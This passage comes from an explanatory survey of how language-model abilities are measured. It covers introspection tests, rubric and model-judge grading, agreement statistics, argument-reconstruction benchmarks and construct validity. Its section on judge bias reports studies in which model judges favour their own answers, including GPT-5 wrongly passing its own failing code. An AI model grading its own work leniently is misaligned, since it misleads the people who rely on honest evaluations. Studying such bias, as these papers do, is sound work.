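Zou and colleagues designed a task in which the model can't infer the answer from the text. The model sees ten labelled positions, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. It has to answer with the label of that position, or "none" if there was no injection. They score only the first token of its answer, so it can't infer the answer from its own reply. Guessing among the ten positions would succeed 10% of the time. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

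| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These rates are probably higher than for typical concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 that had worked best in earlier trials. Results also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, LLaMA named a position in about 87% of the trials without an injection. In trials with an injection, it still picked the right position 35.7% of the time, so it had some information about where the injection was, even though it was very poor at telling whether there had been one.

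The researchers traced these two abilities to different attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They recorded the heads' outputs in one run and substituted them into another. A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select which position it named. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the second position. Replacing the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection suppressed reports, even when the router heads still carried a location.

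Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspective access if the anomaly is inside the network and the report depends on it without passing through any text. Singh and colleagues could reply that a gate that opens when activations look unusual is much like their simple program. Random vectors of the same size didn't let the models find the right position, so the gate is more selective than a check on size, but this doesn't show that the model represents its state as its own. The two groups largely agree that models detect something internal, but disagree about how much more introspection requires.

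It is also uncertain how much injected concepts reveal about ordinary processing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report internal signals and found a moderate overlap between the heads used to report injected changes and those used to report naturally occurring signals. It leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training. It suggests training a different model to predict the first model's reports, another form of cross-prediction.

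### Internal states with a checkable answer

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) avoids injection by asking about states that occur in every conversation. Many recent models contain groups of small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in the previous message. In one of the models Geiping discusses, each layer has 256 experts, so a random guess would be right less than 0.4% of the time. The model's text doesn't mention the choice, but anyone who can inspect the network can look it up.

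Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because an outsider can verify the answer. Ordinary training doesn't expose models to their own routing, so he trained them to report it. He found that they could learn this skill and generalise it without losing other capabilities.

These questions are good but narrow depth probes, and they don't by themselves establish privileged access. The text and the model's parameters determine which experts the model uses, so another model might learn to predict this from enough examples. The questions also don't test whether a model can explain its reasoning. A model could name every expert it used on the harbour charter and still be unable to say how it worked out that the fishing crews suffer most.

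### Self-reports and consciousness

None of these tests bears directly on whether a model is conscious. They measure whether a self-report is accurate and what caused it, and a system could give an accurate report with the right kind of cause without having any experience. Passing them therefore does not show that a model has experiences, even though researchers often treat a person's report of an experience as evidence of it. Someone who accepts a theory linking consciousness to self-monitoring might still consider the results indirectly relevant. Comșa and Shanahan presume that no conscious experience accompanies their temperature example, and Lindsey says he does not seek to address whether AI systems have subjective experience.

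When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model connected it with loudness or shouting and called it "overly intense". He could confirm that he had injected the vector and that the model had identified it roughly correctly, but he could not check whether anything had been intense for the model. He suspects that his prompt encouraged that description.

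## Grading answers that have no single correct form

A program can check a model's report about its own routing against the network's record, which gives the only right answer. Most depth probes have no such record. Two good answers to the harbour question about unpaid fees may share almost no words, and a bad answer may contain all the expected ones. A human or automated grader therefore has to judge each answer, and the grader's mistakes become part of the model's score.

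### Readers, rubrics, reference answers and model judges

The most direct method is to have experts grade the answers. Experts can recognise a good point that nobody expected, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. In part of HealthBench, a large test of medical conversations, two or more physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

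A rubric divides the judgment into smaller ones. For the question of who suffers most from falling behind on fees, it might have four criteria:

- **+3:** names the fishing crews
- **+3:** explains that debt keeps them away from the only place where they may sell fish
- **+1:** points out that a cargo ship can unload at another port
- **−2:** invents a rule that is not in the charter

The score is the points earned divided by the maximum of 7. An answer that names the crews and explains the trap gets 6/7 (0.86), while one that only names the crews gets 3/7 (0.43). Criteria with negative points are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

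A rubric gives no credit for a good point that its author missed. For example, a crew in debt whose boat is already inside the gate could sail out to fish but couldn't get back in to sell the catch. An expert reader would probably reward an answer that noticed this, but the four criteria above don't. Results also depend on how an examiner uses the rubric. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that using MoReBench's expert rubrics differently gives a much more optimistic picture of models' moral reasoning.

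The examiner can instead write a reference answer in advance and check how much of it the model reproduces. This works best when the answer is a short list of claims.

A model judge is a language model that grades answers, with or without a rubric or a reference answer. Model judges are cheap to use; Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, paid about $237 for nearly 130,000 requests.

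### Precision, recall and F1

When a grader compares a model's claims with a reference list, precision is the share of the model's claims that match the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model found. Recall here is a grading score and has nothing to do with recalling facts from the training text. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has one conclusion and the model offers five, one of which matches. Precision is 1/5 = 0.2 and recall is 1/1 = 1, so F1 is 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. A model that offered only the matching conclusion would score 1. Some penalty for the longer list is fair, because a model that lists every possible conclusion will include the right one without having identified it. But if the instructions asked for all the conclusions the premises support, the model may have lost two-thirds of the marks for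 following them.

### Reconstructing moral arguments

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, used F1 to test whether models can follow moral reasoning, separately from whether they share people's values. They took three articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which judges them by duties and rights) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). The model Qwen3.7-Max extracted arguments from the articles as lists of premises with a conclusion. An expert reviewer accepted about two-thirds of the arguments and rejected the rest because they misrepresented the text, had premises that did not support the conclusion, or had a trivial conclusion.

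Each argument supplied up to two questions. In a forward question, the model saw the source passage and the premises and had to give the conclusion. In a backward question, it saw the passage and the conclusion and had to give the premises. One sample prompt uses the philosophical example of a machine that guarantees pleasure but cuts its user off from reality:

1. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
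2. It is not irrational to refuse it.
3. Refusing is rational because friendship, knowledge and achievement have value of their own.

The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing with intrinsic value.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, averaged over three runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.509, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.50 at about one-fiftieth of the cost per question. Every model scored higher on backward questions, by 0.08 on average. Kierans and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can find premises in the passage but has to combine several to reach a conclusion. Naming the theory, defining its concepts or supplying the whole article made little difference.

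The researchers wondered whether models were refusing to engage with theories that their training had taught them to resist. They read Claude Opus 4.5's chain of thought and found no sign of this, but found three other ways it lost marks. It often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one, sometimes gave a more general conclusion than the reference did, and split compound claims. For example, one reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. Models often made separate claims about deception and promises. The judge compared each claim with the whole conclusion, found no match and gave a score of 0.

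### Changing the format

Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions and tested five models. The largest gain came from telling a model how many premises the argument had. The table shows F1 on backward questions for the four models with reported figures, with the largest gain first.

| Model | Asked for all premises | Told the number of premises | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
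| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.143 |

A model can gain this much without understanding the argument any better. Suppose an argument has three premises and the model lists six, two of them correct. Precision is 0.33, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.44. If the model keeps the two correct premises and drops three of the wrong ones, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

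Other changes helped some models and hurt others. When the researchers asked for only the most likely conclusion, GPT-5.1's score on forward questions rose to 0.667, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 0.200 because its one guess was usually wrong. A short explanation of what counts as an argument raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 0.552 to 0.663 when the prompt also named the theory, but barely changed Gemini's.

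When each model used its best format, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Kierans and colleagues warn that this comparison is too generous, because they chose the formats after seeing the scores, which partly selected for lucky runs. They consider it fairer to give every model the same instructions, which explained the scoring and, for backward questions, stated the number of premises. With these instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09. It scored 0.73 on forward questions, while the others scored between 0.44 and 0.52. Format therefore explains much of the original spread between models, but probably not all of it.

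### Removing the source passage

In another experiment, the researchers removed the source passage from the forward questions but kept the premises. Scores barely fell, and some rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27, and GPT-5.1 went from 0.544 to 0.679 when the prompt named the theory. Claude Opus 4.5 had a recall of 0.797 without the passage. Each forward question has only one correct conclusion, so the model included it about 80% of the time. Its precision was only 0.344 because it also gave wrong conclusions.

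Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew these well-known arguments and that the passage sometimes distracted them by suggesting extra claims. The models probably did know the arguments, since the encyclopedia is free online and widely quoted. If so, the questions are not depth probes for these models.

But a model could also do well without the passage by reasoning from the premises. In the example about the machine, a reader who had never heard of the argument could work out from the first two premises that pleasure and pain are not all that matters. Removing the passage from the backward questions would test memory better. There are many arguments for the claim that pleasure is not the only good, so a model that produced the encyclopedia's premises without seeing the passage would probably be remembering them. An examiner could also write new arguments about an invented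 moral theory.

The check is still worth running on any question that comes with a passage. If scores stay the same without the passage, the question does not measure reading comprehension.

### Agreement beyond chance

All these scores depend on the judge, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kierans and colleagues chose it because its marks came closest to a human grader's on a sample of answers. Its agreement with the human, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

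κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 80% of answers and each pass 70%. If they marked at random but kept the same pass rates, both would pass an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Their 80% agreement is thus only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call this level "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect".

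An agreement rate of 80% can mean less when most marks are alike, because graders will then often agree by chance. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models sort rubric criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance would have produced 65% agreement. A version of kappa for more than two graders, which corrects for chance, was therefore only 0.43.

Some studies of rubrics use macro-F1 instead, which is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026) recommends it because it is less sensitive than raw agreement to an imbalance between the two marks. In the HealthBench cases, physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

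### How closely model judges match experts

On HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 as a judge, agreeing with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check and got 0.707. Matching the physicians is a modest achievement because their own agreement is imperfect. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

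Even when experts agree closely with each other, a model judge can agree with them less. *BLUEX v2* (2026) has open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, but the model judge had 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. In most of its errors, the judge marked a criterion as met when the humans had marked it as not met.

The number of marks on the scale may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three judges agreed more closely with human-reviewed labels when they used two marks than when they used three. In *RECITE* (2026), a judge that compared rules for admitting patients to clinical trials had a kappa of 0.694 with experts on a scale from 0 to 4, but 0.292 on a yes-or-no scale. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of marks, because choosing exactly the right mark is harder with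 three options than with two, and the kappa for the five-point scale gives partial credit for near misses.

Graders have the most trouble with borderline answers. Physicians in HealthBench tended to agree about the best and worst answers but disagree about those in between. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model judges marked reports from three research systems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.654 for the weakest system but 0.398 for the top-ranked one, perhaps because its faults were less obvious. Graders may therefore be least reliable when comparing the best models.

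Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Supplying the missing facts might therefore make grading more consistent, although missing context and ambiguous wording together explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adding facts could also spoil a moral question such as the one about Tom's glasses, which partly tests whether the model notices that a fact is missing.

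### Preference for long answers and for relatives

A judge can agree fairly well with experts overall and still favour certain models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one.

A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To allow for this, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. If a model ranks its answer second and the others rank it 4.5 on average, the bias is 2.5 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32.

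Counting how often a model prefers its own answer would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in 18.8% of comparisons, and this low rate hid a small bias towards weak answers.

Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to prevent bias. When the researchers revealed the models' names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. It was about the same with and without a rubric. The judges seem to be responding to something in the text, such as its style or its idea of what a good answer contains. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found evidence that judges favour familiar text. They tested four older families of open models, where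 judges marked answers from other models in their own family but never their own answers. An answer got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference.

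Language models can favor their own answers even when the grading criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether code passes a test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. Some of this may be because GPT-5's rare mistakes are hard to spot. But when the researchers grouped answers by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it was zero in the easiest.

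Only some model judges favour their own answers. Pombal and colleagues measured this bias on HealthBench, using the majority vote of five model judges as the standard. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B nearly 11, but the Llama models did not favour themselves. Criteria with negative points and criteria about communication were more prone to this bias than those about accuracy. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from their own model families after allowing for quality, while Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers.

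Judges also tend to prefer long answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. The researchers also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers scored highly even when paired with unrelated questions, which quality can't explain. The longer answers in Ansari and colleagues' own study may still have been better, though, and physicians had not finished checking the rankings.

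The order of the answers can matter even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judge chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases. An examiner can run every comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but at that rate more than half of the comparisons would be ties.

### Checking the judge on every model

In the argument study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and, in the second round, also one of the models being judged. It did not come first, but it could still have given itself extra marks. Kierans and colleagues chose their judge using answers from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, and they worry that it might be worse at recognising correct claims written in other models' styles.

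One proposal is to compare the judge with human graders on answers from every model in the test, and report the agreement for each. This would show whether the judge grades some models more generously than others. It takes a lot of expert time, though, and the examiner has to repeat it for each new model. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sensibly requires a judge to agree with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. But the physicians checked the judge on answers from a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check can't show whether it favours some models over others.

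An easier precaution is to use a judge from a different developer than the tested model. *JHealthBench-L* reports a second ranking from another judge whenever the main judge and a tested model have the same developer.

### Using several judges

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it. A panel is less help with mistakes that its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He estimated the number of independent votes with the formula

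n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would almost never all be wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

Judges on other panels also made correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges provided as much as 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still outperformed each of its members. The *SynthAVE* judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another from the same family.

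Increasing agreement among judges does not necessarily make their grades more accurate. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the new wording raised the judges' agreement with one another but had no detectable effect on their agreement with experts. Neither kind of agreement clearly improved on two other sets, one of medical conversations and one of general dialogue.

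### Human baselines and flexible matching

Without human scores for comparison, nobody can tell whether an F1 of 0.5 on the argument questions is poor. If philosophers also scored 0.5, the task or the marking would be the likely cause of the low score. Kierans and colleagues name the lack of a human baseline as a limitation. A baseline from one set of questions may not apply to another. Kilov and colleagues found that models generally did better than the public on standard scenarios, but several did worse at picking out what mattered in new ones.

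A more direct remedy for split claims is for the judge to check whether several of the model's claims together state the reference claim, and count them as one if they do. The two claims about deception and promises would then earn full marks. When the model merges two premises into one sentence, the judge can count them separately. The examiner still has to decide how much credit to give for half of a compound claim. If the judge may combine claims freely, a model could also collect marks by listing dozens of fragments, so unused fragments should still count against precision.

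Even flexible matching rewards only agreement with one reference reconstruction, and another reader might divide the same passage into different premises. Graders can instead score a reconstruction on its own merits. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) scores whether the conclusion follows from the premises (validity) and whether the reconstruction is faithful to the source. *ReviewScore* (2025) has a model judge faithfulness by checking whether the reconstruction keeps the author's meaning, gives unclear passages a charitable reading and includes every premise the argument needs, stated or not.

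The two scores can conflict. One argument in the first of these papers is roughly that if there are no moral absolutes, cultures will disagree about morality, and cultures do disagree, so there are no moral absolutes. This is a fallacy, because cultures could disagree even if moral absolutes existed. A faithful reconstruction is therefore invalid, and a model that repaired the argument without saying so would score higher on validity but misreport what the author wrote.

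## Whether a probe measures what it claims to measure

Even a perfect grader can only identify which answers are good. To conclude that a model is good at synthesis, an examiner must also show that the questions test synthesis rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as knowing many facts. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. They needed the idea because they can't measure a construct like openness to experience directly, as they can height. As Kearns explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), researchers can only collect indicators, such as answers to survey questions, and every indicator contains some error.

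### Four kinds of validity

| Kind | Question for a depth probe | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the whole ability? | Every harbour question turns on a debt trap. |
| Convergent | Do models that do well on it also do well on other tests of the same ability? | The best models on one synthesis probe are average on another. |
| Discriminant | Do its scores differ from scores on tests of other abilities? | It ranks models exactly as a trivia quiz does. |
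| Predictive | Do its scores predict how models do later, in real use? | A model handles the case of Tom's glasses well but gives users poor moral advice. |

When two probes of the same ability give different results, the disagreement can be hard to interpret. A model could do well on two-hop questions, which name the links to follow, and poorly on the harbour question about unpaid fees, which does not name them, even if both are fair tests of synthesis.

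A test can lack content validity because it covers too little or too much. If the harbour charter ran to 80 pages, scores would also depend on how well a model handles long documents. Questions borrowed from another test can carry over design choices that made sense only for their original purpose. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score reveals little about how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

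### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often the makers of benchmarks deal with such problems. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 experts kept 445. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its makers drew.

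| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of a similar kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of abilities, such as harmlessness, that experts define in conflicting ways or have not clearly defined. Almost every paper had at least one weakness.

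These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The coding also took judgement, and agreement beyond chance was only about 0.52 on the 46 papers that were each coded by two experts.

The review ends with eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors and argue for the benchmark's validity. The second is probably the hardest for a depth probe to follow. When a question depends on background knowledge, Bean and colleagues advise testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the score, much as the two-hop studies counted only questions for which a model could recall both facts.

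Analysing the model's errors is a check that takes less work. If a model gets the question about the fishing crews wrong because it thinks a quay is a kind of boat, the question tested vocabulary. If the model understood every rule but didn't connect the one on fish sales with the one on debts, the question tested what the examiner intended.

Bean and colleagues also apply their list to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of that skill. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because its makers say the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension, and nobody has separated the effect of reading comprehension from that of reasoning.

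### When every score rises with scale

Larger models trained on more text tend to do better at almost everything, so discriminant validity is hard to show even when convergent validity is easy to claim. In an invented example, a group of models takes two depth probes, A and B, and a recall test. A's scores correlate at 0.92 with B's and at 0.90 with the recall scores, and all three sets of scores correlate at 0.95 with the models' scale.

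The 0.92 looks like strong evidence that A and B measure the same ability. But A is almost as closely related to recall, and scale could account for both figures. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related among models of the same scale. For A and B, with scale written as S, it is

r<sub>AB·S</sub> = (r<sub>AB</sub> − r<sub>AS</sub> × r<sub>BS</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>AS</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>BS</sub>²))

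With scale held constant, the correlation between A and the other depth probe is (0.92 − 0.9025)/0.0975, or about 0.18. The same calculation for A and the recall test gives (0.90 − 0.9025)/0.0975, or about −0.03. A is therefore weakly related to the other depth probe and unrelated to recall, which is the pattern a valid probe should show.

The pattern is very sensitive to small errors, though. Dividing by 0.0975 magnifies any error in the original correlation about tenfold, so if the correlation between A and B were 0.91 instead of 0.92, the result would drop from 0.18 to 0.08.

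Thirty models are too few to establish the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.51 for A and B, and from −0.39 to 0.34 for A and recall. The intervals mostly overlap, so A could easily be more closely related to recall than to B. If B and recall are unrelated at a given scale, the examiner would need about 180 models to bring the margin of error down to the size of this difference, and about 370 for an 80% chance of detecting it. These numbers hold only if the models are independent, but many are versions of the same model or share much of their training text.

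Holding scale constant may also remove part of what the examiner wants to measure. If larger models are better at synthesis, some of the original 0.92 reflects that ability, and the formula removes it along with everything else that grows with scale. So a low partial correlation doesn't prove that a probe is invalid.

Changing one model avoids many of these problems. In Balesni and colleagues' main experiment, for example, models could combine invented facts only when they wrote out the steps. The models' size and knowledge were the same with and without the written steps, so the two-hop score must depend on something besides recall.

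### Separating scale from ability

Kearns proposes a statistical model that includes scale explicitly. It builds on the latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores. In its simplest form, with two abilities, each score is

score = *a* × ability 1 + *b* × ability 2 + error

A program estimates each test's weights *a* and *b* from the correlations between tests. If two synthesis probes had large weights on one ability and a recall test had a large weight only on the other, this would be evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity.

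When Ilić and Gignac applied this method to language models, they found a single factor that influenced scores on every benchmark and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspects that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In the proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, a language model's parameter count can influence its abilities, which in turn influence its scores. Scores also follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, levelling off near the guessing rate at the low end and near 100% at the high end.

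Kearns tested this on 4,395 models and 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as keeping track of shuffled objects, from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after allowing for model size, a far smaller drop than in the invented example. The drop may be small partly because the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale, since two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training.

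The standard method produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variation the factors explained. In the structured model, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that including size shows that the single general ability is an illusion. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve alone was apparently enough to produce two large factors.

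The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). The approach is promising, but it needs far more language models than anyone is likely to test on expert-graded questions. An earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues used only 29 language models, and its fit was poor.

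### Nomological networks

The statistical model looks for abilities in scores that already exist. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should first write down what they expect to find. A nomological network is a stated web of relations between an ability, other abilities and test scores. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. On their account, the meaning of a term like "reasoning" comes from its place in the web. Freiesleben describes four steps:

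1. State which tasks make up the ability and how it should relate to other abilities.
2. Write a test for each task. Check that it covers the task, agrees with other tests of the same task and predicts any real-world performance it stands in for.
3. Combine the results into a score for the ability, and check that it correlates with other scores as the network predicts.
4. If it doesn't, revise the tests or the network.

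Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example and takes the network of expected relations between abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. People who reason well tend to have good working memory, so models' scores on the two should rise together. Reasoning and emotional intelligence should be roughly independent.

An examiner could write a small network for the harbour questions:

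- Scores rise with scores on other tests of combining rules.
- Scores rise with the ability to keep track of many clauses at once.
- Among models of similar scale, scores are unrelated to recall of historical dates.
- Models stop picking out the fishing crews if the examiner deletes the rule on where they may sell their catch.

The final prediction concerns a single model, so the examiner can test it without comparing dozens of models. The list also identifies several results that would count against the probe, which merely saying that it "tests synthesis" does not.

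The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds a stricter view, that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores. He objects that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben considers this standard too demanding for language models, because researchers have mostly traced internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. An ability that causes the scores should also produce the expected correlations, so checking for them is at least necessary.

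This reply is fair for many benchmarks, but Borsboom's objection is stronger against depth probes. Because of the facsimile problem, a model that recites moral arguments may score the same on every test in the network as a model that works them out, and differ only in what causes its answers. Correlations therefore need support from experiments that change the question or the model.

Freiesleben accepts that when scores conflict with the theoretical network, the scores cannot settle which is wrong, but would usually suspect the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature. For example, Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac used data from 591 models to try to sort benchmark tasks into abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, and could not get an acceptable fit. By Freiesleben's reasoning, the tasks are more likely to be at fault than the theory. Kearns thinks it is a mistake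 to apply a whole theory of human cognition to models, because models improve predictably with their number of parameters and people have no equivalent. The failed fit is compatible with either view.

### Validity without an answer key

Checking predictions is also useful for questions with no agreed answer. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) takes its method from stated-preference economics, where researchers ask people how they would vote on, say, a cleaner river at a given cost. No market price shows what a cleaner river is worth to them, so economists check whether the answers change as they should. A scope test, for example, checks whether people value a larger benefit at least as much as a smaller one that it contains.

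Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey on water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up that would raise its taxes for five years. The researchers ran each model ten times on every combination of nine policies, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and three household incomes, for 16,200 votes in total. They took the value of a policy to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were "yes".

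The simplest test is whether support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" in all 600 of its first-round runs, including those where the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded much more sensibly, recommending "yes" in 0% and 8% of runs at that tax level.

The scope tests compared pairs of policies in which one policy included everything in the other, so a model should value the larger policy at least as much. The models violated this rule only once when the policies differed in the depth of the clean-up. When they differed in area, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaning a whole region below cleaning just the household's own part of it in five of eight comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison the researchers could score. The researchers could not score a pair if support for both policies stayed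 at half or more at costs up to $3,000, so a model that always says yes is unlikely to fail.

Haiku's answers also changed with the question format. In an earlier round, when it named the highest tax worth paying for a household with an income of $100,000, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 depending on the policy. In the other format, it recommended that a poorer household pay $3,000. Both formats measure the same value, so the disagreement is a failure of convergent validity.

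Passing the tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but they could still be wrong. Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times those of the people in the original survey, and Terra's averaged about six times. Alexander and Kling also point out that a model could pass by applying a simple rule, such as always answering with a fixed share of income, without considering the policy.

A scope test for Tom's case could vary the number of children on his bus. The share of runs in which a model advises Mara to report him should not be lower with 50 children than with five. But if the model's answer is already "report" in every run with five children, the comparison is as uninformative as Haiku's votes. The examiner would then have to find a version of the case in which the model's answers vary between runs.

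### Tests built for people

All these methods use a score as evidence of an ability, and examiners often justify this by analogy with people. A student who passes a good exam in game theory almost certainly understands it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference works because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

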